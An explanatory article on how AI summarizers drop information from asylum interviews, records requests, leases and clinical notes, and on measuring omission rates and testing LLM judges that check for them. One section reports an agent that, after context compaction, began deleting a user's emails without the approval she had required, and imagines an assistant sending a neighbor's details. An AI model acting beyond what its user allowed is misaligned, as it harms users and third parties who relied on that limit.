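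The lawyers and Open Rights Group want the borders inspector to examine the tools. WIRED reports that the inspectorate has asked the group for more information while it plans next year's inspections, but won't confirm which topics it is considering. The inspectorate pointed to its earlier finding that the effectiveness and reliability of Asylum Policy Search, which looks up information on claimants' home countries, "were varied". That finding was not about the interview summaries, and only six of the 252 officials in the inspector's survey had used the summarizer.

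Inspectors also found evidence that officials had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. If any officials used these tools to summarize interviews, the specialists' 203 checks would not have covered those summaries.

The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, but they may soon be out of date. Open Rights Group reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, and OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. A summarizer's error rate with one model is a poor guide to its error rate with the replacement.

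### Requests with several parts

It's easier to define what a condensed version has lost when the original is a request for records than when it's an asylum interview. An interview is one long account, and people can disagree about which facts in it are important, but a records request is closer to a list, and someone has to act on each part. To a lesser extent, this is also true of complaints and of discovery requests, in which one side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other.

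There don't seem to be any published figures for how often models drop parts of a request when they condense it. The nearest evidence comes from Dewri's privacy policy test and Yadav and Gurugubelli's contract test, in which models missed items even when the prompt asked for them specifically. The models in the contract test had a set list of clause types to look for, whereas a model condensing a request has to work out for itself how many parts there are.

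In an invented example, a tenant writes to a housing association under data protection law and asks for seven things. A model condenses the letter for the records team to "Tenant wants rent account, visit notes, damp survey, staff emails about damp, and decision on transfer."

| What the tenant asked for | In the condensed request? | What the records team does |
|---|---|---|
| Rent account since 2024 | Yes, without the date | Sends this year's account |
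| Notes of visits to the flat | Yes | Sends them |
| Surveyor's report on the damp | Yes | Sends it |
| Staff emails about the damp | Yes | Sends them |
| Recordings of calls to the repairs line | No | Nothing |
| Decision on the tenant's request to move | Yes | Sends it |
| Names of organizations that received the tenant's data | No | Nothing |

The team ticks off all five items in the summary and closes the request. The summary omits two of the tenant's seven items, or 29%, and the rate would be higher if the date counted as a separate item. A model might merge "staff emails" and "recordings of calls" because both sound like correspondence. It might drop the last item because a question doesn't fit a summary of which records the tenant wants.

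The housing association still owes the tenant a response on all seven items. General liability rules determine whether it has a defense if it misses something. But the delay may do permanent damage. If the association deletes call recordings after six months, the tenant's best evidence of having reported the damp could be gone before anyone notices the mistake.

The tenant is better placed than an asylum claimant because the tenant has the original letter and can compare it with the reply. But if the reply just encloses some documents, the tenant can't tell whether the team looked for the recordings and found none or never looked. A reply covering all seven items, with "none held" where appropriate, would remove the doubt, but the team can't write one if it is working from a list of only five.

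Discovery requests often open with definitions that apply to every numbered request after them. Suppose "communications" is defined to include messages on employees' personal phones, but a model gives the people doing the search a summary of only the numbered requests. Those people could respond to every request on their list without searching any personal phones.

Complaints are harder because people seldom number their grievances, and a summary that omits one can keep the complaint from reaching the right team. A patient might write to a hospital about a canceled appointment and a rude receptionist, then mention that a neighbor received the patient's test results. If a model shortens this to "complaint about canceled appointment", the complaint goes to the bookings team, who have no reason to look for a privacy breach.

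### Instructions lost during a long task

AI assistants also condense users' requests. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the user's instructions, the files the assistant reads and the results of its actions can fill that window. Many assistants then use context compaction, in which the model summarizes the session so far and continues from the summary without the original messages.

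A restriction is especially easy to lose this way. Suppose an officer at the housing association tells an assistant, "Collect the records for all seven items, but don't send anything until I've removed other people's details." After the assistant reads hundreds of emails, its context window fills up, and compaction produces this summary: "Task: answer the tenant's records request. Items 1 to 5 collected. Remaining: items 6 and 7, then reply."

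That would be a good progress report. The task and the completed work come up throughout the session, but the restriction appeared only once, at the beginning. The assistant has been obeying it by not doing something, so the record of its actions doesn't show that the restriction exists. The assistant then collects the last two items and sends the tenant a file that includes a neighbor's phone number and complaints. As with the sublet flat, the omission harms someone who saw neither the request nor the summary.

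Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar incident in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to take no action without approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which by Yue's account lost the instruction to wait for approval. The agent started deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

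This is a single incident, diagnosed by the user. An agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context window, and the two failures look alike to the user. To tell them apart, an investigator could read the compaction summary, or restore the original instruction and see whether the agent obeys it. Zhu and colleagues traced lost facts in a similar way, but they tested whether agents could answer questions, so their results don't show how often agents lose restrictions.

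Software can protect some restrictions without relying on the summary. It can keep the user's first message word for word and give it to the model again after each compaction. It can also block the assistant from sending email until the officer approves, which works even if the model has lost the instruction. Restrictions that a user adds halfway through a task are harder to protect. If the officer mentions, while answering another question, that the surveyor's home address is confidential, the software has to recognize the remark as an instruction before it can preserve it.

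## How can an omission rate be measured?

The tenant's letter to the housing association asked for seven things, so it was easy to count what the summary had lost. Leases and consultations don't come as numbered lists, and someone has to draw up a list before there is anything to count. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Decide who will read the condensed text and what they will use it for.
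2. List the items in the source that this reader needs, before looking at the condensed text.
3. Grade the importance of each item by a written rule.
4. Mark each item as kept, altered, partly kept or missing.
5. Report the omission rate separately for each kind of item, such as duties, deadlines and exceptions.

Researchers have tried most of these steps on medical notes or court cases, though apparently not all of them together on whole contracts.

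Measuring an omission rate starts with identifying the reader, because a tenant and a landlord need different items from the same lease. A list of required items for "anyone interested in the lease" would include nearly every sentence, so any summary short enough to be useful would have a high omission rate.

### Why the list must come from the source

A common shortcut is to have an expert write a summary and check how much of it the model's version contains. This works only if the expert's summary is complete, which is a strong assumption.

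Fox and colleagues tested the assumption in the companion paper to their census of AI scribes. They had a model compare 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of the same consultations. The notes came from two public collections that researchers use as answer keys. PriMock57, which has mock British primary care consultations, supplied 53, and ACI-Bench, which has simulated American ones, supplied 45. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how someone understood or treated the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

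Missing facts made up 56% of these discrepancies. The rest included plain errors and lost hedges, for example, when a doctor's "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

A single model audited the PriMock57 notes by a strict standard. The notes are terse by design, and some of the clinicians would no doubt defend what they left out. But a note can be good enough for a colleague and still be a poor reference for measuring omissions. If both the clinician and the AI scribe leave out an allergy, comparing their notes will not reveal the omission.

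A fixed checklist avoids that problem but misses facts that fit none of its items. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summaries of 100 US civil rights cases, using a 26-item checklist designed by legal experts that included the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. Of the experts' own summaries, 78% contained facts that fit none of the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. Similarly, a standard checklist for leases would include the rent and the deposit but miss an unusual clause requiring the tenant to keep the heating on all winter. The checklist is still a useful reminder of what to look for, as long as someone also reads the lease.

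Fox and colleagues built their lists by having a model extract facts from the transcripts alone, without seeing any note. Each entry contained one fact and a supporting quote of up to 25 words, and had to preserve any ambiguity in the transcript. Models then checked the lists for unsupported entries, missing or trivial facts, and anything from outside the transcript.

They tested this method on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had human-written lists of facts. The model recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts (99.4%). It also found 13 important facts missing from the lists, mostly safety advice and symptoms the patient had denied.

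Real recordings were harder. With the first version of the instructions, 19 of the 57 lists for PriMock57 still had material faults after a round of correction, partly because the model had presented garbled speech as definite fact. After several fixes, the researchers had to discard only four lists.

The model's lists were also too long, averaging 42.4 required facts per consultation against 24.1 in the human lists. A scribe would have been penalized for omitting facts that no clinician would write down. The researchers therefore separated core facts from background, which brought the averages down to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the collection.

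Nobody seems to have run the same check on contracts, and there are reasons to expect worse results. In *ContractEval*, Liu and colleagues found that models were much less accurate on rare and long clauses. If one model writes both the summary and the item list, it may overlook the same clause in both, and the omission will not be counted. A person should therefore compare a machine-made list with the contract clause by clause and look up each defined term. For the lease in which "rent" includes the service charge, the item should read "unless rent or service charge is in arrears".

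### Grading importance by a written rule

Unless omissions are graded by importance, a summary that drops the color of the front door scores the same as one that drops the arrears exception. But graders often disagree when they have no rule to follow. Fox and colleagues had two models grade 171 details from consultations this way, and the models agreed on 66% of them, which is weak agreement once chance is taken into account.

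Cohen's kappa does this. It measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models had a kappa of only 0.177 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31), which implies that they would have agreed by chance on about 59% of the details.

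The researchers then wrote a rubric with a series of tests that sort errors into three grades. An error is critical if it would plausibly change what the next clinician does, removes a safety net, or creates a hidden risk. It is supporting if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who can't choose between two grades assigns the lower one. With the rubric, two models agreed on about 87% of 683 details, and kappa rose to 0.662 (0.59 to 0.73).

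The improvement can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the two runs also differed in other ways. In the run without the rubric, the graders were two generations of the same model family, and the researchers had to match details across separately written lists. In the run with it, the graders came from different families and graded identical details. When the researchers applied the rubric to the harder, matched comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement.

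Agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. The rubric made the models harsher. One rated 64% of a set of details critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Two clinicians, one of them an author, used the rubric to regrade 32 errors from the census. Their grades matched the models' in 25 cases and were never more than one grade off.

The rubric needs little change for a lease, since "would the reader do something different?" is already the test for a material omission. Evaluators could also ask for comparisons instead of grades, as Sancheti and colleagues did with their lawyers. This method is efficient because choosing the most and least important of four sentences settles five of the six possible pairings. When the researchers split the lawyers' answers in half and used each half to rank the sentences, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66. But a ranking doesn't show which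 omissions are material, because the least important sentence in a harsh lease may matter more than the most important one in a mild lease.

Competent graders will still disagree about individual cases. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians 250 suspected omissions that their detector had found in 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. The rate is therefore 5.6 or 2.8 meaningful omissions per summary, depending on whether one clinician's judgment is enough, so a study should report both counts or explain how it settled disagreements.

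The clinicians reviewed only what the detector had flagged, so neither figure is an omission rate. To find what the detector had missed, they would have had to read about 580 sentences for each hospital stay.

### Weighting facts by their effect on a diagnosis

The importance of a medical fact depends on what might be wrong with the patient. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) takes this into account when measuring omissions. GPT-4 reads a conversation between a patient and a doctor, lists up to ten possible diagnoses, and separately lists the facts. It then finds the facts a summary leaves out and scores each in two ways.

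One score measures general importance. A critical fact scores 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. The other score measures uniqueness. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to, and each fact in a group of size |S| scores 1/|S|. If pain and swelling both suggest inflammation, each scores 1/2, because a doctor who reads about only one can still suspect inflammation. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that points to a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1, even if that infection is unlikely.

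The penalty for an omitted fact f is the highest of its scores, and the summary's total is the sum of the penalties:

total = Σ max(i_f, u_f⁰, …, u_fᵏ)

where i_f is the importance score and the u_f terms are the uniqueness scores for the groups that include the fact.

In one example, a 49-year-old with congestive heart failure had been feeling tired and dizzy. The summary omitted the patient's low hemoglobin (1 point) and slightly reduced heart function (0.5). It also left out a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness (0.1 each). The five omissions totaled 1.8 points. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

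Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with 80% of GPT-4's judgments about whether the summary had omitted the fact, and with 89.3% of its importance grades. However, the importance grades were already filled in when the doctors saw them, and people often leave a plausible answer unchanged.

The importance grades would work for contracts, but uniqueness would add little. Duties can't stand in for each other the way symptoms can when they are evidence of the same illness. A tenant who reads about the duty to insure the contents won't guess that there is also a duty to repair the windows, so nearly every duty would be in a group of one and get the maximum uniqueness score.

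The total also isn't divided by the number of facts in the consultation. A long consultation contains more facts that a summary can omit, so its summary will tend to get a worse total than a summary of a short one, even if both keep the same share of the facts.

### From marks to rates

The omission rate fixes this because it divides the missing items by the listed items. Its importance-weighted form is

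weighted omission rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and mᵢ is 1 if the item is missing and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a model condenses the lease clause about notice and subletting, together with two minor provisions, to "The tenant can end the lease with two months' notice if rent is up to date. Subletting is restricted." With MED-OMIT's weights for importance, a tenant's list might look like this:

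| Item in the lease | Kind | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant may end the lease early | Right | 1 | Kept |
| 60 days' notice | Condition | 1 | Altered |
| Notice in writing | Condition | 1 | Missing |
| No early end if rent is in arrears | Exception | 1 | Kept |
| No subletting | Prohibition | 1 | Partly kept |
| Subletting allowed with consent | Exception | 1 | Missing |
| Landlord sends a rent statement every April | Duty | 0.5 | Missing |
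| Landlord repainted the hall in 2023 | Background | 0.1 | Missing |

Four of the eight items are missing, so the omission rate is 50%. The weighted rate is 2.6/6.6, or 39%, because two of the missing items are minor. Researchers choose the weights, so a study that uses them should also give the unweighted rate for critical items, which here is two in six.

The altered item doesn't count toward either rate, but can be just as harmful. A tenant who gives two months' notice on January 1 will usually have given 59 days.

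Partly kept items are the hardest to score. Schumacher and colleagues count "pain" as an omission if the patient reported "severe pain". Dou and colleagues give half credit when one version of a fact contains the other. If "subletting is restricted" counts as missing, the plain rate in the example rises from 50% to 63%. With half credit, it is 56%. The simplest approach is to report partly kept items separately and let readers apply their own rule.

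People also find these cases the hardest to mark. Two clinicians working with Lin and colleagues independently judged whether a hospital summary stated, indirectly reflected or didn't reflect each of 300 sentences from the patients' records. They disagreed on 57, and 33 of those disagreements were over whether the summary reflected the sentence indirectly or not at all.

A marker should search the whole condensed text before calling an item missing. In the corrected notes that Fox and colleagues used for their tests, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. A list also prevents double counting, because each item gets one mark. The census of AI scribes had no such safeguard, and by one method of grouping, its 618 verified findings came from about 265 distinct errors.

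Omission rates need to be measured separately for each kind of information, because an average can obscure the worst results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Dou and colleagues tested, scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but between 0 and 0.12 on three types of settlement information. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these low scores barely affected the average. Eight cases is also a small sample, so anyone testing how well summaries keep a rare kind of clause should deliberately collect contracts that contain it.

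It would be quicker to ask experts to rate a summary's thoroughness. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), junior physicians typically needed about 11 minutes to read a patient's notes and a summary and rate the summary on nine qualities, including thoroughness. But the longer the notes were, the more the thoroughness ratings varied. Ratings are useful for a first look at many summaries, but a tenant's adviser can't tell from a score of 4 out of 5 whether the summary includes the arrears exception.

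### Forty duties at 2% each

A low omission rate can still leave most summaries incomplete. Suppose a contract has 40 duties, and a model has a 2% chance of losing each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 survive is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

About 45% of summaries contain every duty, 36% omit exactly one, and 19% omit two or more. For 95% of summaries to be complete, the chance of omitting any given duty would have to be about 0.13%, or one in 780.

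The result changes if losses cluster. Suppose the 40 duties are in ten clauses of four, and the model either keeps or drops each clause whole. If each clause has a 2% chance of being dropped, each duty is as likely to be lost as before, but 82% of summaries are complete. The incomplete ones are worse, since each lacks at least four duties.

A tight word limit could have the opposite effect by forcing the model to drop one duty to make room for another. In the extreme case, no summary loses more than one duty, so the losses are spread across as many summaries as possible.

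| How the model loses duties | Average loss per summary | Summaries with all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 0.8 | 45% |
| In whole clauses of four | 0.8 | 82% |
| All 40 or none | 0.8 | 98% |
| Never more than one per summary | 0.8 | 20% |

The same 2% omission rate can therefore mean that anywhere from 20% to 98% of summaries are complete. A study should count the complete summaries directly instead of leaving readers to estimate that number from the omission rate.

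A model is also more likely to omit some duties than others. If it always keeps 36 of the 40 and has a 20% chance of omitting each of the other four, the overall omission rate is still 2%. But for a tenant whose dispute depends on one of those four, the risk of omission is ten times that rate.

### When a test finds nothing missing

Suppose a reviewer checks 150 independent items and finds none missing. The true omission rate could still be well above zero, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for how high it might be. They were writing about side effects in small drug trials, but the arithmetic is the same:

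upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

where n is the number of items and α is 0.05 for a one-sided 95% bound. For 150 items, this gives 1.98%. If the true rate were 2%, a test of 150 items would still find nothing missing about 5% of the time. The "rule of three" is a quicker approximation that divides 3 by the number of items, which gives 2%.

A perfect score on 150 items is therefore compatible with the 2% rate that would leave more than half of the 40-duty summaries incomplete. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such summaries are complete, a reviewer would need to check about 2,340 independent duties and find none missing. Checking 59 contracts and finding every summary complete would show the same thing with nearly the same amount of work, and it is safer because it doesn't assume that the duties within each contract are independent.

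These bounds also assume that the reviewer would have noticed an omission. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before interpreting a result of zero. A reviewer who reads the summary and then skims the lease for anything surprising could easily find no omissions, whether the sample has 150 items or 1,500.

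### Why items from one contract are not independent

Items from the same contract share a summary, so a single fault can cause many omissions. If the software cuts the contract off before the last schedule, for example, the summary omits every duty in that schedule. A sample of 600 items from 20 leases therefore gives less information about the omission rate than 600 items from 600 leases.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models that ask several questions about each document. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the test with different material. In slightly simplified form, the clustered version is

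SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ]

where n is the total number of items, s_ic is 1 if item i in contract c is missing and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the overall omission rate. The formula adds up the deviations within each contract before squaring them, so several losses in one contract increase the result much more than the same losses spread over several.

Suppose 12 of the 600 items are missing, an omission rate of 2%. Treating the items as independent gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If all 12 are missing from the same lease, the clustered standard error is about 1.9 points, more than three times as large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was also about three times the ordinary one on one reading comprehension test. In the census by Fox and colleagues, allowing for clustering doubled the width of the interval for the share of suspected errors that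 survived review.

The formula isn't useful when no items are missing, because every deviation is then zero and so is the standard error. Suppose the 150 items from the earlier example come from five leases. The upper bound is still 2% if the model omits items independently of each other, but it is 45% if the model keeps or omits all of a lease's items together, because the test then has only five independent results. The appropriate bound is probably between the two, but the test results aren't enough to determine it.

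The contract may be the wrong unit of analysis. If a letting agent uses one template for all its leases, ten of them may differ only in names, dates and rent, and a model that omits an exception from one will probably omit it from the others. It would be better to treat contracts that share a template as one cluster.

Summarizing the same lease several times reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words but doesn't solve this problem. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, it is better to spend the money on more leases. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make results more consistent, because this changes the behavior being tested.

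### Comparing like with like

Longer summaries have room for more items, so differences in omission rates can reflect differences in length. For the longest cases Dou and colleagues tested, the experts' summaries averaged about 1,200 words, while those from most of the commercial models were typically 500 to 800. The models might have omitted less if their summaries had been as long as the experts'.

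The fairest comparison gives every writer the same source and the same word limit. Testing each product without a word limit is also useful, because that is how people will use it. An AI scribe that omits fewer facts only because its notes are twice as long may not be an improvement for a doctor who has to read 30 of them.

The source's length matters too. Croxford and colleagues found that physicians rated summaries as less thorough when the patient's notes were longer. An omission rate from three-page leases is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a 60-page commercial lease.

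An omission rate should be compared with a baseline from human summaries, since people leave things out too. A model's omission rate of 6% for exceptions is less alarming if lawyers with the same word limit omit 8%. The lawyers should know who the reader is and have a realistic amount of time. Markers should check all the summaries against the same item list, without knowing which ones a model wrote.

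When two writers, such as a model and a lawyer, summarize the same contracts, the best way to compare them is to calculate the difference between their omission rates for each contract and then average the differences. Miller explains that this removes much of the noise that comes from some documents being harder than others. If a schedule is so badly drafted that both the model and the lawyer overlook it, the shared omission doesn't affect the difference between their rates.

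### A minimum reporting form

Published omission rates are hard to use when researchers don't describe how they counted. The marking instructions matter most, as Fox and colleagues showed by having the same suspected errors reviewed strictly and then leniently. In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide to testing language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing results beyond a test's intended scope.

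A form with the following entries would give readers enough information to interpret the omission rate from a test of contract summaries, and would let another team repeat the test.

| Entry | Example from an invented test |
|---|---|
| Reader and purpose | Tenants who are deciding whether to sign and won't read the lease |
| Contracts | 60 residential leases of 8 to 15 pages, based on 24 templates |
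| Item list | 2,400 items; two housing lawyers worked from the leases alone, with one duty, condition, exception or deadline per item |
| Importance | Three grades, with the rubric attached; the lawyers agreed on 84% of items (kappa 0.65) |
| Condensed texts | Model, version, date and full prompt; three summaries of each lease, with a 400-word limit |
| Marking | Instructions attached; two markers who didn't know who had written each summary, with their rate of agreement |
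| Omission rate by kind | Duties and prohibitions 1%, deadlines 1%, conditions 4%, exceptions 6% |
| Other marks | Partly kept 3%, altered 1% |
| Complete summaries | 48% contained every critical item |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each rate, with leases clustered by template |
| Human comparison | Lawyers' 400-word summaries of the same leases, with the same list and markers |

A law firm or housing charity that can test only ten leases can still estimate a limit on how often summaries are incomplete. If all ten summaries are complete and the leases are independent, the upper 95% bound on the share of incomplete summaries is 26%.

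## Can automatic checkers or human reviewers find what is missing?

Experts need hours to draw up an item list by hand, which is practical for a test of 60 leases but not for every document that a hospital or housing association condenses. A second model can instead compare each condensed text with its source, or a person can look it over before anyone relies on it. Both methods are quicker and find some omissions, but they miss a great many.

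### Finding deleted lines

The simplest form of the task is to compare a text with a copy that is identical except for some deletions, which a simple program could do perfectly. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on this task, using poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software on GitHub. The models were given each original and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and were asked to list what was missing.

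The researchers scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few others. If extra lines weren't penalized, a model could get full marks by copying out the whole poem. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the software changes. The researchers also tested three of the models with lines inserted instead of deleted. Those models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the software changes.

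Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble spotting deleted lines because of attention, which weighs how relevant each token is to the others. A model can give weight to the tokens in an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy. When the researchers marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

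This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the added words also mark where to look, which would help a person too. The contrast with insertions may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and probably stood out in a poem for reasons unrelated to attention.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to check a nearly complete clinical note, where one allergy may be the only thing missing.

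All 14 models tested in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* date from early 2025 or before, and the benchmark's website lists no newer ones. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) reuses the set-up, but to study how models cope with text whose words have been broken up. Models from late 2026 may do far better on deleted lines. But as Fu and colleagues point out, solving their test wouldn't show that a model can find omissions in general, because it covers only word-for-word deletion. A summary rewords nearly everything, so a checker has to decide whether the meaning of each item has survived. Newer models have shown the same weakness on that harder task. For instance, GPT-5.4 was far less accurate on omissions than on hallucinations in the test on Korean legal texts.

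### Eight ways to ask a judge

The most detailed evidence comes from the companion paper to the census of AI scribes. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on a list drawn from the transcript, and the other was the same note with a single planted error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202.

Facts were hard to remove completely because clinical notes repeat them. The researchers made 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, but their checks confirmed in only 71 that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally. They therefore also made notes in which a fragment of the fact remained, or in which the main statement was deleted but a second mention remained.

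The researchers tested eight designs of LLM judge on 495 of the pairs. Some designs checked only that the transcript supported the note, while others also checked that nothing important was missing. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers either asked it once or combined eight answers.

The first two columns of figures show how often each judge rated the flawed note below the complete version. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note presented on its own.

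| What the judge checked, and how it answered | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes or no, eight times | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
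| Support and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Even these comparisons overstate how well the judges would work in a hospital, which has only one note and no complete version to compare it with. The hospital needs to know the checker's detection rate, meaning the share of notes with an omission that it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of complete notes that it wrongly flags. Neither rate is enough alone, since a checker that flags every note has a detection rate of 100%. The judge with the highest detection rate, 42.3%, also flagged nearly a third of the complete notes. After the researchers accounted for repeated runs on the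 same notes, the difference between those two rates could have been due to chance.

Rewording the judge's prompt did little to improve detection. Fox and colleagues included a judge from their company's product, whose prompt said that omissions "are NOT errors". Deleting that exclusion lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%, but all three versions flagged 12.1% of the complete notes. The researchers also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The gains disappeared on consultations the software hadn't used.

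These results are limited because the judges could not reason before answering and could write at most 1,024 tokens. When one of the plain judges could reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested with two of the eight designs, scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, against 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content. A newer model with room to reason will probably score higher than the judges in the table, but scores on omissions have stayed below scores on added or altered content in every such variation so far.

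### Turning one question into many

If someone asks a judge "Is anything missing?", there is no passage for it to examine. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is a much easier question, because it names what to look for. Fox and colleagues built a checker that replaces the general question with a series of specific ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
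2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. A model looks again for any fact that the judge marked absent.
5. The software flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. It detected 39.7% of critical omissions.

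The researchers also found a way to do the work in a single model call. They used a prompt from the rewriting software that instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. The judge did poorly with this prompt at first, when it had no room to follow the instruction. With room to reason, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, including 58.9% of those with a critical one, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

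The single call costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, so a doctor has to reread the whole note to find the problem. The pipeline returns the missing fact, its importance and a quote from the transcript, so the doctor can confirm or dismiss the flag in seconds.

Schumacher and colleagues had already used a list of facts to measure omissions in 2023. Fox and colleagues estimated how much the list itself contributes. On a subset of the notes, a judge without the list scored 0.57 on omissions. The same judge scored 0.63 when it had the list but still gave the note one overall score, and 0.79 when it gave a separate verdict on each fact. The list therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

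Averaging the judge's verdicts into an overall completeness score also makes omissions harder to detect. The judge found an average of 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. With the cutoff set to flag 2.1% of complete notes, the average detected 7.6% of the omissions. At the same false alarm rate, the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% using the same verdicts. Someone checking a lease summary would likewise do better to ask about each item and act on any critical "no" than to ask for a completeness score out of 10.

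The pipeline may have succeeded because it resembles the way the researchers made the test, since both start with a model's list of facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues respond that a crude fact-listing method with entirely different prompts ranked the pairs about as well, which is decent evidence against this explanation. They also gave a doctor ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which. The doctor agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but was an author of the paper, and ten notes is a small sample.

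The pipeline scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, well below all eight judges, because an invented fact doesn't make any listed fact disappear. Anyone who uses the pipeline needs a separate check for hallucinations. The single call scored 0.98 on the same content.

### The omissions that still escape

Both methods miss nearly every omission when the main statement of a fact is gone but a second mention survives. The single call flagged 53.3% of the notes from which a fact was missing entirely, 27.9% of those that kept a fragment, and 7.0% (4 of 57) of those that kept a second mention. The pipeline flagged none of those 57.

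Someone who reads all of such a note will find the information, but in 55 of 61 such pairs the surviving mention was under a different heading from the deleted one. A note might say nothing under "Allergies" but explain three paragraphs later that the doctor avoided clindamycin because of a past reaction. A pharmacist who checks only the allergy section would miss it. A lease summary could fail the same way if it gave the rule about arrears under "Paying your rent" but not under "Ending the lease early", where a tenant planning to move would look.

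Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, so that a fact counts as missing if it isn't in the section where it belongs. They haven't tested this. It would presumably raise more false alarms, since good notes don't repeat every fact under every relevant heading.

### From a flag rate to an estimate

A hospital could run a checker on all its notes and report the share that it flags. That share is not the share of notes with an omission, because the checker misses some and wrongly flags others. If p is the true share, then

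flag rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the single-call checker flags 15% of a hospital's notes. With its detection rate of 36.9% and false alarm rate of 6.2%,

p = (0.15 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062) ≈ 0.29

About 29% of the notes have an omission, nearly twice the share that the checker flagged. Passing the checker doesn't guarantee that a note is complete, since about 21% of the passed notes would have an omission, compared with about 70% of the flagged notes.

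The estimate is also imprecise because the 6.2% false alarm rate comes from only 7 flags on 112 complete notes. The rate's 95% interval runs from 3.1% to 12.3%, and putting those two values into the formula gives estimates of 35% and 11%. The correction is even more sensitive to error when a checker's detection and false alarm rates are close together. For the yes-or-no judge with 42.3% detection and 32.1% false alarms, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by about ten points.

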